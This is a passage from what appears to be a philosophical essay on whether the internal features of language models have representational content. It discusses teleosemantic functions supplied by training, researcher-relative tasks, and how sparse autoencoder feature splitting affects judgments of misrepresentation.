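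Landau and Keren think functions are a better place to look for content. On Shea's theory, training can supply functions, so a model has a better claim to have them than Swampman does. It is still unclear which functions training supplies, because it selects the numbers that determine a whole model's behaviour. A feature may survive because it helped to predict text, because raters liked its effects, or because it happened to accompany something useful. Baker and colleagues add that later training can give an existing state a new role. The known-name features might first have helped a model to continue biographies and only later come to control whether it answers questions. Their function, and perhaps their content, would then have changed without much change in what activates them.

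Baker and colleagues are more willing than most teleosemanticists to let content depend on the investigator. They distinguish three senses in which scientists use "representation": any state that carries information, a state that a system could use for some purpose, and a state that it does use. Their example is a brain area that responds to faces and sometimes to electrical outlets, which can look like faces. In the first sense, the area represents faces or outlets. In the second, if we assume its task is to recognise people, it represents faces and misrepresents outlets as faces. They say this sense provides no way to settle which task we should assume. The third sense requires evidence of the state's actual effects, but even then a single state may have several roles.

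Harding accepts this dependence openly, because she stipulates the task. Williams wants the training history to determine the task. His approach is better if we want to know whether the model itself has gone wrong, rather than whether it has failed to do what a particular researcher had in mind. But a model may have been through several kinds of training with different standards of success, and people then use it for tasks that none of that training covered. Training history can narrow the choice without reducing it to one option, so Egan's view that theorists choose among contents to suit their purposes is more plausible for these features than for the frog.

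Researchers' purposes also affect which vehicles they find. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so a feature for dogs might become features for dogs, wolves and foxes. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that one of these descriptions must be the true one, and compare the choice to studying an animal's organs or its cells. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain or control a model's behavior, but harder to accept when the question is whether the model has made a mistake. On the coarse description, a passage about a fox activates the dog feature, which looks like an error. On the finer description, it activates the fox feature and there is no error. The model's activity is the same in both cases, so deciding between them would require finding out whether its later layers treat the fox as a dog.
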